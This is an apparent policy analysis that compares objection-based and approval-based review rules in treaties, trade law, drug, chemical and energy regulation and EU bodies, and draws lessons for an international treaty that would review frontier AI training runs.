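The chemical treaty's low bar for inspections helps only if a government requests one, because the treaty's secretariat cannot open an investigation on its own initiative, according to a speech to the council published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025). The staff still prepare for a request, and the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) responds to a 2003 instruction to stay ready. Meanwhile, governments use gentler methods. In its *Statement to the 111th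 session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government pressed Russia to answer written questions under the convention's clarification procedure, which does not involve a site visit.

Governments may be reluctant to accuse another state because they fear retaliation, or embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. An AI reviewer would learn of new runs without accusations, because every company above the threshold would have to file. But if only a member state could request a pause halfway through a run, governments might be just as reluctant to ask for one.

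In the chemical council's ordinary votes, abstentions can block a decision. A substantive decision needs the support of two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28. In July 2020 the council condemned Syria over sarin and chlorine attacks by 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions. If two of the supporters had abstained, the decision would have failed with only three members opposed.

### Trade rulings before and after 1995

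World trade law has used both defaults for deciding whether to adopt a ruling in a dispute between governments. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a panel of experts heard the dispute, and its ruling became binding only if the member governments adopted it by consensus. Consensus meant that no member at the meeting formally objected, so the losing government could block the ruling against itself.

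Losing governments often let rulings through anyway, partly because they expected to win other cases and wanted those rulings respected. But when panels ruled against European restrictions on banana imports in 1993 and 1994, the members adopted neither report.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work in 1995, reversed the rule, so its members now adopt a ruling unless they decide by consensus not to. The loser can no longer block adoption, because the winning government would have to join that consensus. The members have never rejected a ruling this way. When the banana dispute returned, they adopted the new ruling against Europe in September 1997.

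This is unusually good evidence about the effect of a default, since the product, the defendant and much of the argument stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because the WTO agreements also contained new trade rules and the 1997 case included new complaints. Adoption also didn't guarantee compliance, and Europe and the Latin American exporters did not reach a settlement until 2009.

Negative consensus also moves power from the members to whoever writes the report. In an AI treaty, a staff recommendation to refuse a run could take effect unless every member opposed it. One worried state could then uphold any refusal, just as the developer's government could uphold any approval. Because the staff would in effect make the decision, governments would fight over who chose them.

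#### The empty Appellate Body

That is roughly what happened at the WTO. The 1995 reform also created an Appellate Body of seven members, three of whom would hear each appeal. Governments no longer needed consensus to adopt its rulings, but they still needed consensus to appoint its members.

The United States complained that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body exceeded its authority and took too long. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of one member, and from 2017 it blocked the selection of replacements. By 11 December 2019 only one member remained, too few to hear a new appeal. That member's term ended in November 2020. By 2025 other governments had proposed filling the seats more than 80 times, and the United States had blocked the proposal each time.

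A losing government could then appeal to a body that had no one to hear the case. Member governments cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so the ruling would stay unadopted indefinitely. This gave losing governments back much of the blocking power that the 1995 reform had taken from them. Some governments agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but that helps only when both sides in a dispute have joined the agreement.

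This case shows why the drafters of an AI treaty should check every decision the reviewer depends on, including appointments, budgets and quorums. Scher and colleagues would have the Executive Council appoint the technical body's Director-General and adopt its budget. Both decisions need consensus, so either the United States or China could weaken the technical body without vetoing anything it does. A treaty could reduce this risk by keeping officials in post until their successors arrive and carrying over last year's budget if members cannot agree on a new one.

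### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council used a default to get around the vetoes of its permanent members. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and Resolution 2231 ended earlier UN sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution.

The negotiators therefore made continued sanctions relief depend on a vote. Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Vetoing that resolution would let the sanctions return, so no state could use a veto to block them.

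France, Germany and Britain sent the notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the council voted on a draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Four members voted for it, nine against, and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

The default probably decided the outcome. Security Council resolutions need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. If restoring the sanctions had required a resolution, the nine members who opposed further relief might have supplied just enough votes, but Russia or China, which both voted to keep the relief, could have vetoed it.

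Governments had already disputed who could use the procedure. The United States tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Most council members disagreed, the council did not vote on the relief, and most governments acted as though the sanctions had not returned. In 2025 Russia and China rejected the European notification too and refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

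An AI treaty could copy this design by making a permit lapse 30 days after a member challenges it, unless the council votes to keep it. The developer's government could not save the run with a veto. But a rival could use challenges to stop runs it did not consider dangerous, and the treaty would have to define which states could bring a challenge. Iran's case cannot show how often states would abuse such a power, because few states had it and they rarely used it. That case also concerned sanctions relief that had lasted almost ten years, while the hypothetical company's training run would be over in 90 days.

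### Tied votes at the US energy regulator

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews the rates and rules of US electricity companies. Under the Federal Power Act, a company files a change at least 60 days before it is due to take effect, and the change takes effect unless the commission rejects or suspends it. FERC has five seats, but one was empty in the autumn of 2021, and the four commissioners tied on two major filings within two weeks.

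The first came from PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which wanted to narrow a rule on minimum bids in its auctions for power-plant capacity. The two Democrats supported the change and the two Republicans opposed it. The second was a plan by Southern Company, Duke Energy and other utilities for a new electricity trading platform in the south-east. The Republicans supported that plan and the Democrats opposed it. Both filings took effect, the first on 29 September and the second on 12 October.

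The ties favoured whoever had filed, regardless of which party supported the filing, even though the law puts the burden on a utility to justify a rate increase. Two unconvinced commissioners cannot reject a filing without a third vote. A burden of proof guides each member's vote, but it does not decide the outcome of a tie. An AI treaty that made developers prove safety would have the same gap if an objection rule decided ties.

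FERC's experience also shows why a treaty should let someone challenge a deadlock. After an earlier tie over a New England power auction, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that it could not review the result because the commission had issued no order. Since Congress changed the law in 2018, a tie that lets a rate change take effect has counted as an order that can be appealed, and each commissioner has had to explain their vote in writing. Opponents challenged both of the 2021 results. One appeals court upheld the PJM change in 2023, while another sent the dispute about the trading platform back to the commission.

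A FERC rate is easier to reverse than a frontier training run. The commission can reopen the rate later, and customers who paid too much can sometimes get money back. If a court took two years to review a tied vote on AI training, it would rule long after the run had finished.

An odd number of members would not prevent such ties. FERC has five seats but tied when one was vacant. A council of fifteen that excludes the developer's home state has fourteen voters, and any member may be absent or abstain. A treaty could give the chair a casting vote, but governments would then compete for the chair.

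## What happened when laws switched from objection to approval?

The United States has twice replaced objection-only review with a rule that requires a positive decision, for new drugs in 1962 and for new industrial chemicals in 2016. Researchers can compare the years before and after each switch, but the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the switch, because Congress also raised the standard that products had to meet.

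### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models that draws on the history of drug law. The following year the U.S. Congress (1938) made companies file safety tests before selling a new drug. An application took effect on the sixtieth day unless officials postponed it in writing, to day 180 at the latest.

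An application took effect if officials did not object, but the company still had to show that its drug was safe. Officials had to refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, if the results did not show that the drug was safe, or if there was too little information to tell. Once an application had taken effect, the burden of proof moved to the government, which could suspend it only if there was new evidence of danger or the file contained an untrue statement.

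In September 1960, the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey had joined the agency a month earlier, and her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

Kelsey's recollections, which the FDA later published, describe how officials coped with the deadline. On day 59 of every application, reviewers got a reminder to send the company a letter if they had any concerns. The staff feared that somebody would be "asleep at the switch" and a drug would go on sale by default. Kelsey understood that this had happened once.

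A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey each reviewed part of the thalidomide file, and any of them could hold it up. The chemist, who read German, caught mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals might have survived large doses only because they absorbed so little. Kelsey thought that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies.

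The reviewers told Merrell that its application was incomplete. Merrell sent more information, and the reviewers found more gaps. The FDA historian John Swann says in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that this restarted the 60-day clock several times. Without the restarts, even the longest postponement would have run out in March 1961.

The extra months allowed time for better evidence to appear. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linking long use of thalidomide to painful nerve damage. She and her colleagues then asked what months of exposure might do to a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more, though it offered to print a warning on the label. On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide after reports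 of birth defects.

#### The rule or the reviewer?

Kelsey could hold thalidomide back because Merrell had to show that it was safe. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, and she describes the agency's objections as largely theoretical. If the FDA had needed to prove danger, it would probably have had no case until the news came from Germany. Luck also played a part. Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* calls it "a stroke of luck" that the file reached Kelsey.

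This protection was fragile because an application took effect by default if officials missed a deadline. With a new deadline every 60 days, the application could have faced about seven between September 1960 and November 1961. If officials missed one deadline in a hundred, an application with seven deadlines would take effect by default about 7% of the time. Under an approval rule, a forgotten application would have remained unapproved.

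One famous success is also weak evidence that the law kept out harmful drugs in general. Merrell's own cholesterol drug MER/29 went on sale in 1960 under the same law and caused cataracts. In April 1962 FDA inspectors visited Merrell's laboratories and found falsified records of animal tests, and the company withdrew the drug days later. An approval requirement would not necessarily have stopped MER/29 either, since a reviewer who believes false data may approve a drug as readily as fail to object to it.

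Thalidomide still reached some Americans. The 60-day rule governed sales, but companies could give out unapproved drugs for testing, so Kelsey's letters could not stop Merrell from distributing it that way. As part of a publicity drive, Merrell had supplied thalidomide to about a thousand recipients whom it had not listed for the FDA. It told some doctors not to worry much about keeping records. *Certified Safe* cites an FDA count of 17 abnormal births in the United States.

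### After 1962: fewer drugs, bigger files

The 1938 law prohibited the sale of a new drug unless "an application" was effective. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *§ 355. New drugs*, requires "an approval of an application" to be effective. With this change, a company could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA hadn't objected. The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days to decide, but a company still had to wait if the agency missed that deadline.

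The same amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. They also tightened the rules for testing drugs on people. Any fall in the number of new drugs could therefore come from the switch to approval, the new evidence requirement or the tighter testing rules.

The number of new drugs fell sharply. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies introduced about 41 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient had not been on the market before) a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He used earlier trends in demand for medicines to predict what would have happened without the amendments, and attributed essentially the whole fall to them. He concluded that consumers had lost more by missing out on new drugs than they had gained by avoiding ineffective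 ones.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins argued in a 1975 comment that Peltzman's method did not reliably measure what consumers gained from better information. Other critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that a model based on demand could miss a shortage of scientific opportunities.

Comparing countries helps with the second problem. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States between 1960–61 and 1966–70, and about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. Something besides the American law was clearly making new drugs harder to find. But the American fall was twice as steep, which suggests that the law had a real effect, though a smaller one than Peltzman estimated. Britain had introduced its own safety checks after thalidomide,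 so the comparison may miss part of regulation's effect in both countries.

#### Default or proof of effectiveness?

The new default probably accounts for the smaller part of the fall. Before 1962, an official with doubts could already stop a drug by declaring its application incomplete, as Kelsey did. The default mattered directly only when nobody objected in time. If such oversights were as rare as Kelsey believed, removing automatic approval would have kept very few drugs off the market.

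The requirement to prove effectiveness had a large effect even where the default played no part. Congress applied it to drugs that companies were already selling under the 1938 law, and by 1984 the FDA had completed action on 3,443 of these products and found 1,051 of them not effective. A dispute over products containing citrus bioflavonoid reached the U.S. Supreme Court. These products had passed the old review years earlier, but the FDA withdrew its permission to sell them because the maker had submitted no "adequate and well controlled investigations".

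Applications also grew longer. According to Kelsey, the thalidomide file had four volumes, each about as thick as a city telephone directory, while 150 to 200 or more later became normal, partly because of the effectiveness evidence. Three people could review four volumes in 60 days, but they could not have reviewed 200 in that time, whether or not the law treated silence as approval.

The change in default is more likely to have contributed to delay. Under the old rule, a drug could go on sale after two months if nobody objected. After 1962 it had to wait until someone reached its file and signed an approval, and by 1991 the average wait was 33 months. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the fee laws from 1992 onwards saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000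 years. Other studies of the review deadlines in those laws found more safety problems among hurried approvals, but not all of those problems led to withdrawals. Philipson's estimate compares slow approval with fast approval, so it is evidence about the harm from waiting but cannot settle whether silence should count as consent.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let a company make a new industrial chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency acted. Since June 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding on each new chemical before the company can start production. The agency still has 90 days for its review, which it can extend to 180, but if it misses the deadline, the company has to wait.

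EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* says that the agency made formal risk findings on about 20% of filings under the old law and "dropped" the other 80% from review. Michal Freedhoff, who helped draft the 2016 law and later ran the EPA's chemicals office, told senators in March 2026 that the EPA dropped some filings because it was reasonably confident the chemical was safe, and others because the 90 days ran out before it could act (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). Nobody at the hearing gave a figure for each group, so the 80% can't be treated as the share of filings that the EPA failed to act on in time.

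The table combines those statistics with EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. It compares the last three full fiscal years under the old rule with the three fiscal years through September 2024.

| | 2013–2015 | 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard notices for new chemicals, per year | 628 | 176 |
| Orders imposing conditions, per year | 33 | 100 |
| Those orders as a share of cases | 5% of notices filed | 59% of reviews completed |
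| Notices withdrawn, per year | 57, in the face of EPA action | 34, for any reason |
| If the EPA misses its deadline | The company may start | The company must wait |

The rise from 5% to 59% exaggerates the change. Under the old law, the EPA also issued about 128 rules a year that let a chemical go ahead but required companies to notify the agency before certain new uses. If these rules are counted, the EPA restricted roughly a quarter of new chemicals in 2013–2015, though some of the rules concerned filings from earlier years.

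Outright refusals stayed rare under the approval rule, which affected companies mainly through conditions and delays. The EPA completed 2,267 reviews between June 2016 and April 2025 and issued orders blocking only 23 chemicals, at least until the company supplied more information. A court later cancelled nine of those orders. Companies withdrew another 466 notices, some perhaps because they expected a refusal or had tired of waiting.

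The law also left officials a great deal of discretion. Of the chemicals it decided on, the EPA allowed 77% without an order in 2019 and 19% in 2023, under the same statute. An international body with a power of approval could likewise become stricter or more lenient when its leaders changed, without any amendment to its treaty.

#### The backlog

The EPA estimates that having to make a finding on every notice increased its workload about fivefold. From 2021 to 2023 it received 666 valid notices and completed 476, so the queue grew by 190. It finished about seven reviews for every ten notices, close to the ratio in the earlier example, where a reviewer receives six files a month and can finish four.

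On 28 May 2026 the EPA had 453 new chemicals under review. Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). The council represents chemical makers, but an independent count also shows little progress. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), which includes applications for small-volume chemicals, puts the backlog at 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January.

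Companies also cause some of the delay. In April 2025, 136 of the 427 notices under review were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. Richard Engler, a chemist who spoke for an industry coalition at the Senate hearing, blamed poor submissions as well as the EPA's errors, limited resources and reading of the law. Freedhoff said the office had about 40 fewer staff than at the end of the Biden administration, when it had roughly 360.

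#### How much did the new default cause?

Industry groups link the fall in filings to the 2016 law. The American Chemistry Council dates the steepest decline to 2017, but the EPA's figures for standard notices show a larger fall in 2019, to 178 from 371 in 2018. In October 2018 the EPA had raised the ordinary fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000. Some companies probably stopped filing for chemicals they might never have sold. Others may have turned to foreign markets, as Engler says many of his coalition's members did.

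The 2016 law also changed what the EPA had to find before issuing an order. Under the old law, the agency had to find both that it lacked information about a chemical and that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment would have substantial exposure to it. Now the EPA must issue an order if it lacks information, even without either of the other findings. This probably explains much of the rise in conditions, while the new default explains why a late review keeps a chemical off the market.

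Nobody has shown how much illness or pollution the 2016 law prevented. The number of EPA orders is a poor measure, because orders addressing serious and trivial risks count equally. Engler told senators that the EPA restricts even biodegradable products that qualify for its own list of safer ingredients. Freedhoff pointed to decades of contaminated water and toxic waste sites that earlier reviews might have prevented, but did not estimate how much of this came from chemicals the EPA had let through unexamined.

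### Proposals to change the chemicals rule again

The EPA's power to charge fees was due to expire in September 2026, which gave Congress a reason to reopen the law. House and Senate committees began hearings in 2025, and both published drafts in early 2026.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's draft bill, *To amend the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), would keep the approval requirement but make restrictions harder to justify. In most cases the EPA would have to find that an unreasonable risk was "more likely than not" to occur. The draft would also replace "shall" with "may" where the law now requires the agency to issue an order. If the EPA missed a deadline, its head would personally have to explain why in writing, but the company would still have to wait. Drafters can therefore move a law partway back towards objection-only review while keeping approval as the default.

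The draft would also let the EPA exempt a chemical that another OECD country had approved for the same use. The EPA would presume the foreign approval was sound unless evidence showed otherwise. An international AI body could treat a national regulator's approval the same way, though its members would first have to trust one another's regulators.

The Senate draft also contained a "more likely than not" standard, which Senator Alex Padilla attacked at the March hearing. He said the EPA could do nothing about a chemical it thought had a 45% chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Engler replied that the EPA currently wants about 99% confidence before it allows a chemical without restrictions. If both descriptions are right, the dispute is over chemicals with a 1% to 50% chance of posing an unreasonable risk.

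Padilla also feared that chemicals would gain approval because an understaffed agency had missed its deadline, and Freedhoff compared this with the 1976 law. Engler's law firm, Bergeson & Campbell, disagreed in *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). It found that a chemical whose review was late could reach the market only through a "stewardship" pathway, which would permit specific uses under an enforceable plan. The firm has clients who would benefit from faster reviews, but even on its reading, the draft would bring back deemed approval for some chemicals.

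In August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). A stopgap funding law then extended the EPA's fee powers (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). After Democrats won both chambers in November, Aidala thought Congress might still renew the fees by year's end but would probably leave the rest of the law alone (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

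### Thirty days to start a clinical trial

US drug law still uses an objection rule for clinical trials. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its plan, the results of animal tests and details of how it makes the drug. The company may begin the trial 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA can impose a hold if it has too little information to judge the risk, so it does not have to prove that the trial is dangerous.

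Lapteva and Pariser, two FDA researchers, reported in 2016 that the agency had put 125 (8.9%) of 1,410 new applications from 2013 on hold. This shows that an objection rule can be more than a formality when the reviewer has enough staff and can object to missing information. It does not show that the other 91% were safe, or that reviewers examined them all equally well.

A trial can start if the FDA does not respond in time, but the agency's silence does not lift a hold. When a company asks the FDA to lift one, the agency must answer within 30 days, and the trial stays stopped if the answer is late. The agency can also impose a hold on a trial that has already begun.

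A review board, often at the hospital or university running the trial, must also approve the plan, and volunteers must normally give informed consent. An AI treaty that copied only the 30-day rule would leave out these protections. The nearest equivalent to the board would be a national regulator that must approve each run before the international body's review period begins.

There are good reasons to make it easier to start a drug trial than to sell a drug. Nobody can judge a drug without evidence from trials. A first trial usually involves a few dozen people, starts with low doses and monitors the volunteers, so a mistake harms few people and doctors can stop quickly. An approved drug may reach millions, and Kelsey recalled that withdrawing one was "quite a tedious procedure".

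Requiring approval for experiments does not guarantee safety either. In 2006 Britain's medicines regulator authorised the first human trial of an antibody called TGN1412. Six volunteers suffered organ failure within hours. Animal tests had not predicted the reaction, and the regulator had no better evidence than the company. Researchers gave all six men the drug within a short time, so a rule to treat one volunteer first and wait would have protected the other five.

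### Is a training run more like a trial or a product?

A training run resembles a clinical trial in that developers learn what a model can do largely by training it. Few outsiders encounter the model during the run, and the developer can pause to test it. If the clinical trial rule were copied for training runs, the hypothetical company with the 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run could file on 1 March and start on 31 March unless the international body imposed a hold.

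The comparison with drug trials is weaker for frontier runs. A first drug trial uses a small amount of a substance, and the company still has to manufacture the rest. A training run makes the whole product, which thieves can copy or staff can use before any regulator approves its release. The people a stolen model might harm are also not volunteers, and no review board has asked for their consent.

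Smaller training runs are closer to a low-dose trial. A company could train a model with a hundredth of the planned compute, about 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and submit the test results with its plan for the full run. An objection rule might be enough for the small run, with an approval rule for the large one. However, the small model may lack the capability that makes the large one dangerous, much as the animals given TGN1412 did not have the reaction that the human volunteers had.

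*Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval both before and after training. Before training, the developer would need an authorisation covering the model's details, timetable, expected capabilities and security measures. The regulator would monitor the run and work with the developer on a list of requirements for deployment. After training, the developer would have to show that the model met them. The proposal is based mainly on how US regulators certify aircraft. It requires approval before training partly to guard against theft and unauthorised use inside the company.

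The comparison with drug trials is most likely to mislead when a company uses a model internally. Merrell called its thalidomide giveaway a trial, although much of it served to promote the drug. An AI company could likewise describe a model as experimental while thousands of its employees used it to write software or run other AI systems. A treaty with an objection rule for training and an approval rule for release would also need to define when internal use stops being part of the experiment. Otherwise a company could use the model widely for months before it had to ask for approval.

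## How have international bodies used objection and approval powers over national decisions?

Under the drug and chemical laws, a single agency decides whether a company can sell its product. An international AI body would usually review a training run after a national regulator had approved it. Other international bodies have had similar powers to approve or object to national decisions on bank licences, telecoms rules, nuclear experiments, exports to Iraq and mines on the ocean floor.

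| Reviewer | What it reviews | Time to act | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank (ECB) | A national authority's draft licence for a new bank | Ten working days, extendable once | The bank gets its licence |
| European Commission, telecoms | A national regulator's draft rules for a market | One month, plus two if it has serious doubts | The regulator may go ahead |
| European Commission, Euratom Treaty | Particularly dangerous experiments that could affect another member state | No limit | The experiment may not take place |
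| UN committee on Iraq sanctions | Contracts to sell goods to Iraq | A no-objection period | The sale may go ahead |
| Council of the International Seabed Authority | Mining plans that its expert commission recommends | Normally 60 days | The plan passes |

### Bank licences in the euro area

A company that wants to open a bank in the euro area applies to its national authority, which checks the application against national law. If the application fails, the authority rejects it without referring it to the European Central Bank (ECB). If it passes, the authority sends the ECB a draft licence. Under the EU's 2013 regulation on bank supervision, the draft counts as adopted unless the ECB objects within ten working days. The ECB may extend that period once, by another ten working days, if it can justify the delay.

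The ECB's discretion is narrow. Its implementing rules, also available on Better Regulation, require it to grant a licence to any applicant that meets all the conditions, so it cannot reject a bank because it thinks the country already has enough banks.

Silence also counts as consent inside the ECB. Its Supervisory Board prepares complete draft decisions, which take effect if the Governing Council, the ECB's top decision-making body, does not object (European Central Bank, 2017). An earlier decision (European Central Bank, 2015) gives each Governing Council member at most five working days to consider a draft in writing, so that the council can agree on any objection, with reasons, within ten working days. The ECB's entire ordinary period for a licence is also ten days, so a contested case would probably need the extension.

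The ECB therefore has about two weeks to consider a draft licence, or four with the extension, which is less than half the 60 days in the AI example. It can work this quickly because the national authority has already done the full review and both apply written conditions. The ECB also supervises banks after they open and can withdraw a licence, so it can later correct a mistaken approval.

The ECB can stop a licence that a national authority wants to grant, but it cannot approve an applicant that the authority has refused. This protects other countries from a lenient authority, but it doesn't help a bank whose home authority is too cautious or wants to protect a local competitor. An AI treaty in which a national refusal is final would have the same bias, and a government could use this power to keep a foreign company from training on its territory.

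### Vetoes over telecoms rules

A national telecoms regulator in the EU normally has to define a market and find that a company dominates it before ordering that company to open its network to rivals. Under the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 EU law, the regulator must first send its draft measure to the European Commission, which has one month to comment. If the Commission raises no serious doubts, the regulator may adopt the measure. If the Commission has serious doubts about the market definition or the finding of dominance, the regulator must wait another two months, during which the Commission may order it to withdraw the draft.

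The Commission usually cannot veto the remedies a national regulator chooses, such as the price at which rivals may use the network, but it can delay them and recommend changes. This split makes some sense, because a common definition of markets keeps the rules consistent across borders, while a national regulator knows more about its own country's networks and prices.

The Commission is now seeking wider veto powers. On 21 January 2026 it proposed a regulation to replace the code and several other telecoms laws (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Digital networks act legislation*, 2026). The International Bar Association's *The Digital Network Act proposal* reports that the regulation would extend the Commission's veto to remedies. The Commission would also keep sole control of the list of markets that regulators should examine, which the association compares to an on/off switch for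 the whole system of network access. It would gain a veto over national plans for allocating radio spectrum as well (Agence Europe, *With Digital Networks Act, European Commission definitively abandons introduction of network fees*). The proposal follows the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, so it can become law only if the Parliament and the member states' governments both agree (European Parliament, *Digital Networks Act*).

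The number of formal vetoes or objections would understate the influence of the Commission and the ECB. A national regulator that learns of serious doubts can rewrite or withdraw its draft, and then no veto is recorded.

Governments might accept a similar split for AI. An international body could veto a national regulator's finding that a run falls below the compute threshold, or that a developer has tested its earlier models properly, but leave the safeguards to the regulator. The 2026 proposal suggests that this limit may not last, so governments that agree to a narrow veto should expect the body to ask for a wider one.

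### French nuclear tests in the Pacific

Of the five arrangements, only the Euratom Treaty makes every activity it covers wait for a positive answer. The 1957 treaty deals with nuclear energy in what is now the EU. *Article 34* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) requires a state that plans "particularly dangerous experiments" to take additional health and safety measures, after obtaining the Commission's opinion on them. The state also needs the Commission's assent if the effects are liable to reach another member state's territory. The article has no deadline and no rule for what happens if the Commission doesn't reply, so an experiment that needs assent cannot lawfully proceed without it.

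For decades the rule seems to have had little effect on the experiments most likely to warrant it. France tested nuclear devices in French Polynesia from 1966 to 1991. A British minister told Parliament that the government was not aware of any notifications under Article 34 since 1963 (Hansard (1993)).

The rule got its best-known trial in 1995, when France announced a new series of tests. The Court of First Instance's *Marie-Thérèse Danielsson, Pierre Largenteau and Edwin Haoa v Commission* (1995) sets out what happened:

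- **13 June:** France announces the tests.
- **28 July:** the European Parliament asks the Commission to make sure that France observes Article 34.
- **5 September:** France carries out the first test, at Mururoa. The next day the Commission's president, Jacques Santer, says that the Commission cannot yet tell whether Article 34 applies.
- **18–29 September:** three Commission officials inspect the monitoring systems.
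- **1 October:** France carries out the second test.
- **23 October:** the Commission concludes that Article 34 does not apply.
- **27 October:** France carries out the third test.

The Commission took 132 days from the announcement to decide whether France had to consult it, and France carried out two tests in that time. No one was responsible for stopping the tests in the meantime. The treaty required the Commission's assent for a certain class of experiment, but it had no default rule on whether an experiment could go ahead while the Commission decided if it belonged to that class.

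#### Who had to prove what

The delay had much to do with a lack of evidence. The inspectors found the monitoring generally satisfactory, but France had kept them out of some facilities and withheld some information. A contemporary article on European Sources Online reported that the Commission had to rely on data from France and was apparently "completely hamstrung". CORDIS's *Commission publishes draft report on French nuclear tests* records that the Commission asked France for material to help it judge whether the tests were particularly dangerous. The Independent reported a draft letter demanding the data within five days and before any further test. France supplied more information on 17 October.

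The Commission was also divided. One of its experts told The Independent that the tests were certainly dangerous enough to be stopped, and the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, lobbied to take France to court. Another article on European Sources Online reports that Santer told the European Parliament the Commission would need scientific and technical proof that France had broken the treaty. This requirement turned an approval rule into something close to objection-only review. France no longer had to convince the Commission that the tests were safe, and it continued them while the Commission saw too little evidence of danger.

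When it did decide, the Commission interpreted "particularly dangerous" to mean posing a perceptible risk of significant exposure of workers or the public to radiation. It found that even in the worst case the tests would meet the EU's basic safety standards. It added that France would not have needed its assent anyway, because the radiation was not liable to reach another member state. The nearest territory belonging to one was Pitcairn, a British island about 800 kilometres from the test sites. On this view, the Commission could have issued at most a non-binding opinion.

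Governments also disputed whether the treaty covered weapons. The Commission thought that Article 34 applied to military experiments, and the European Parliament agreed in a resolution (published by the disarmament network PNND). France and Britain disagreed. Three days before the Commission's decision, a British minister told the British Parliament that the treaty did not apply to nuclear weapons tests (Hansard (1995)). In 2005 the EU's Court of Justice sided with the two governments in a case about a British military reactor.

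#### Three residents of Tahiti

Three people living in Tahiti, some 1,200 kilometres from the test sites, asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the Commission's decision. Its president dismissed the request on 22 December, 20 days after the court registered it. He accepted that the Commission had probably made a decision with legal effects. But an individual could challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it affected them in some special way. He found that this one affected the three "in the same way as any other person residing in Polynesia". France held its sixth and last test in January 1996.

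An AI treaty can avoid the worst disputes over whether a run needs review by using a compute threshold, which a company can check in advance. If the treaty uses a vaguer trigger, such as dangerous capabilities, it should bar the run until the body has decided whether the trigger applies. The treaty would also have to state explicitly whether it covers military training runs. Otherwise, a government that objected to foreign review of them would argue, as France and Britain did, that the treaty had never covered them.

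### Contracts to supply Iraq

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council cut off most trade with it. The later oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend the money on civilian goods, but the UN controlled the account. Iraq agreed a contract with a foreign supplier, and the supplier's government sent it to UN staff in New York. The staff could themselves approve contracts for food, medicine and other goods on a "fast track" list. They sent everything else to a committee of the Security Council's 15 members, any of which could put a contract on hold.

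A contract passed if no committee member objected, and a single objection was enough to stop it. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the committee had more than 2,100 contracts worth about $5.1 billion on hold in April 2002. The United States was responsible for about 90% of the holds. For comparison, the UN had approved more than $23 billion in contracts since the programme began, though some of the holds would later have ended.

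The held goods included $34 million of water trucks, for which the committee wanted more technical details, and $9.2 million of oil-well equipment with detonators and explosive charges. Another $1.5 million of insecticides and equipment to make farm tyres was held because the goods included chemicals with military uses. One suspect item held up everything else in the same contract.

Holds were common even among recent contracts. By the end of April 2002, UN staff had sent the committee 970 applications for the programme's tenth phase, according to a report to the UN Security Council (2002). The committee had approved 661 of them, or 68%.

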